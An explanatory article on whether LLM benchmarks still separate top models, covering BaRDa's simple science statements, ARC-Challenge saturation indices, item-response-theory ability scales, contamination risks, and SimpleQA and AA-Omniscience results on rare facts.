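None of this gives a BaRDa score. A model can answer a four-option question by ruling out three of the options, but it has to judge a single statement without alternatives to compare. Because some of BaRDa's labels are wrong, even a model that judged every statement correctly would score below 100%.

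### Does ARC still separate the best models?

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a number. They take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. The saturation index is

e^(−R²)

which is 1 if the models are level and falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the noise. They call an index of 0.7 or more high. By that standard 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined were saturated.

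Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error in an unusual way, using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. ARC-Challenge then counts as having about 34 questions instead of 1,172. On Tencent's four models, this method gives an index of 0.85 for ARC-Challenge and 0.35 for SimpleQA. With the real number of questions, the index for ARC-Challenge drops to 0.003, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as very low. When they made the same change on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

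The gap of about 24 questions between Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 on ARC-Challenge is probably more than chance. But it is a poor basis for ranking them, since small changes in the test's set-up also affect the scores. DeepSeek reported 95.3% for the DeepSeek-V3 base model with 25 solved examples in the prompt, while Tencent got 94.7% for the same model with none. That difference is about a third of the spread between the four models.

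Older benchmarks seem more likely to be saturated. Of those less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to show whether secrecy helps. Larger tests were less often saturated, partly because the saturation index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

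If the questions are sound and the models really can answer them, scores clustered near the top mean that the models have mastered the task, not that the benchmark is faulty. This appears to be the case for large models on elementary science.

### Getting more out of an easy test

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) asks whether a saturated test can still reveal which models are stronger. Its science questions were 200 from ARC-Challenge, 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, and 210 from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The researchers placed models from 2023 to 2026 on one scale of ability with a statistical method called item response theory. In their version, the probability of a correct answer is

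P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c the chance of guessing right. On the science scale, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of −0.91 and Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the 2026 models, has 1.76.

The formula shows why most of that difference disappears on an easy test. With a set to 1, GPT-4 would have a 94% chance of correctly judging a hypothetical true/false statement with a difficulty of −3, where guessing works half the time. Kimi K2.6 would have a 99.6% chance, about 5 points higher. On an open question with a difficulty of 2, where guessing doesn't help, their chances would be 5% and 44%, a gap of 39 points.

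To recover the lost information, the researchers looked at how models reached their answers. They grouped models by half-year of release and counted a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. A language model then read two correct solutions to the same question and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers calibrated these judgments on the older models, whose ability they knew, and used them to predict how newer models would do on the harder questions.

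The predictions worked fairly well overall. Their average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one. In science the error fell from 0.65 to 0.21, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The method failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. It underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2 to 3 units, more than the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same scale.

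BaRDa in its current form could not benefit from this method. Its prompt forbids explanations, so a correct answer is only "yes" or "no", and the judge has no reasoning to read. In the science part of the study, hiding the models' reasoning more than tripled the prediction error. A researcher could ask for reasons and give them to the judge, but would then be testing a model that had reasoned before answering.

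### Three obstacles to comparing generations

Suppose someone ran BaRDa on a current model tomorrow and got 93%. Comparing this with GPT-4's 87.1% would be harder than it looks.

The first obstacle is that OpenAI has retired the old models. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same test on the same day and use the same program to parse the replies. Without the old models, a researcher has only the published averages.

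Open models, which anyone can download and keep, could partly fill the gap. On the science scale from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, Google's Gemma 2 27B has an ability of −0.89, almost the same as GPT-4's −0.91. Nous Hermes 2 Yi 34B, at −1.64, is close to a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, at −1.68. A researcher could run BaRDa on these two open models first. If their scores were near GPT-4's 87.1% and GPT-3.5's 82.6%, they would be reasonable stand-ins. The scores might not match, because the scale is based mostly on hard exam questions and doesn't measure how readily a model says "yes".

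The second obstacle is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. ARC and WorldTree have been public since 2018, QASC since 2020 and EntailmentBank since 2021. Contamination from these sources was already possible in the original test, because three of its four models came out after all of them. BaRDa's own statements and labels have also been online since December 2023, so a model trained in 2025 may have had both in its training data.

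A model that has seen the test dataset may score well by remembering its labels, without knowing the facts the test is supposed to measure. Learning from a web page that metal conducts electricity is different, because the model has then learned the fact. BaRDa's disputable labels can help detect memorisation. GPT-4 rejected "soil does not contain energy", which is labelled "true" but is false as physics. If a much stronger model accepted that statement and most others like it, memorised labels would be a likely explanation. Another check is to write new statements about the same facts and see whether accuracy falls.

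The third obstacle is that newer models may reason or search the web before they answer. With search on, the score measures how well a system looks things up, and the model's own knowledge hardly matters for a statement such as "The Dodo was flightless". Reasoning is harder to exclude because some models cannot answer without it, though Hy3 preview does so by default.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) sensibly runs ARC-Challenge twice, once for a direct answer and once with a prompt that tells the model to reason. It also includes a version machine-translated into Italian, which might make memorised English wording less useful. If BaRDa were run both ways, the direct score would be the one to compare with the 2023 scores. The difference between the direct and reasoning scores would show how much a model gains from thinking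 about a simple statement.

### Rarer facts

Models' scores can still differ widely on tests of obscure facts. OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024, with 4,326 short questions that each have one correct answer. Paid workers wrote the questions and answers, and OpenAI kept only the questions that a second worker independently answered the same way. The questions were also chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. The four base models in Tencent's April 2026 table answered between 26% and 34% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

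Google's SimpleQA Verified, from 2025, is a smaller and cleaner version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. According to Epoch AI, Google removed questions that were too similar, balanced the topics and corrected the reference answers. It also selected some of the questions to be hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dates, people and numbers each make up about a fifth of the answers. Only 16% of the questions are about science and technology.

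*DeepSeek V4*, a web page that reproduces results from DeepSeek's technical report, gives 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% for GPT-5.4. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Gemini is far ahead and the other two are too close to rank. Part of Gemini's lead may come from answering more often, since Epoch AI found that an earlier Claude model declined to answer most of these questions unless told to guess. All three companies have since released newer models.

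A model's result also depends on the choice of score. Google takes the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right would score 40% on the first and 80% on the second, for a combined score of 53%. Epoch AI reports only the first figure because it is easier to interpret. It also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had seen the questions in training, so contamination is a problem for rare facts too.

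Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources, so the reference answers depend on those sources and on how accurately the model read them.

The main score runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer raises it, a wrong one lowers it and declining to answer costs nothing. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as this description suggests, the share of wrong answers follows from the published figures. These are the leading results from August 2026:

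| Model | Right | Score | Wrong (implied) | Neither (implied) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback | 65% | 43 | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 61% | 37 | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5, next effort level down | 60% | 35 | 25% | 15% |

When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The leaders have clearly improved, but the best of them still gave a wrong answer to about one question in five when it could have declined.

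With the penalty, a model that has a probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half. BaRDa has no such penalty, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. The lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that evidently declines nearly everything it can't answer, so a low rate doesn't indicate wide knowledge.

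### Why a model can ace one test and fail the other

DeepSeek-V3 correctly answers 94.7% of ARC's school science questions but only 26% of SimpleQA's questions. Guessing explains very little of the gap. If the model knew a share k of the ARC answers and guessed the rest from four options, its score would be k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 94.7% would mean that it knew 93%.

The main reason is how often each fact appears in the training text. The fact that metal conducts electricity is stated or implied on thousands of pages, while a minor sculptor's birth year may appear on two. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that models hallucinate disproportionately often when a subject is rare.

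Facts of elementary science also support one another. A model trained on text about copper wires, lightning rods and the danger of using a metal ladder near a power line can infer in several ways that "metal conducts electricity", even if that sentence never appeared in its training data. It can't infer the sculptor's birth year from other facts, so reasoning helps little there.

The selection of questions widens the gap further. SimpleQA favors questions that strong models got wrong, so a score of 26% does not mean that a model knows only about a quarter of the facts people ask about. ARC-Challenge consists of questions that two simple programs got wrong in 2018, which is a much weaker test of difficulty today.

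Tencent's table only partly fits the expectation that more parameters help most with rare facts. Kimi K2 has about three and a half times as many parameters as Hy3 preview, and leads it by 8 points on SimpleQA but by less than one point on ARC-Challenge. However, DeepSeek-V3 is more than twice as large as Hy3 preview and does no better on either test. The models also differ in their training data.

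### What a simple-statement test is still good for

Such scores are still useful for small models, many of which are far from the ceiling. On LLM Reference's list, IBM's Granite 3 base models score 54.3% on ARC-Challenge with 2 billion parameters and 63.4% with 8 billion. This 9-point gap is more than four times the spread between the four large models in Tencent's table. People run small models on phones and laptops, often without a connection to look anything up, so it helps to know which elementary facts the models get wrong.

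Developers can also use such scores to check whether changing a model has reduced its abilities. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a model trained further on military tasks, whose developers used ARC-Challenge, among other tests, to check for damage to its general abilities. Compression carries a similar risk, as Fu and colleagues found with Mistral 7B.

Training a model on science does not guarantee that it will write about science more reliably either. Abu Ahmad and colleagues had models write paragraphs about 2,500 scholarly concepts and compared science-trained models with the general ones they came from. The science-trained models were less reliable on average, but the decline was uneven. SciTulu 70B scored almost the same as its general counterpart for factual support, 0.655 against 0.656, while its score for citing real publications was 0.177 against 0.300. Running a few thousand simple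 statements before and after the training would take very little compute and would show whether elementary knowledge had declined too.

Such checks work best if the researcher compares the two versions statement by statement. Suppose a compressed model newly fails 60 of 9,000 statements and newly passes 20. Its accuracy has dropped by only 0.4 points, which is within the noise when comparing two separate scores of about 95%. But if compression had done no net harm, the 80 changed answers should split roughly evenly, and a split of 60 to 20 would be very unlikely. A large, easy test is well suited to this comparison, even when its overall score is no longer informative. Wrong labels do less harm here than in a ranking, since both versions are scored against the same ones.

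The remaining use is to find errors on facts that nobody should get wrong, such as GPT-4's "no" to "Humans have hearts". For this, the list of errors matters more than the score. BaRDa would need cleaning first, because if even 1% of its labels were wrong, 90 false alarms could make a handful of real mistakes hard to find. A smaller set checked by experts, like the cleaned benchmarks of Vendrow and colleagues, would work better. If a model made no mistakes on 1,000 such statements drawn at random, its error rate on statements of that kind would very probably be below 0.3%. Even at such a low rate, a science tutor used by a million pupils could give thousands of wrong answers a day.
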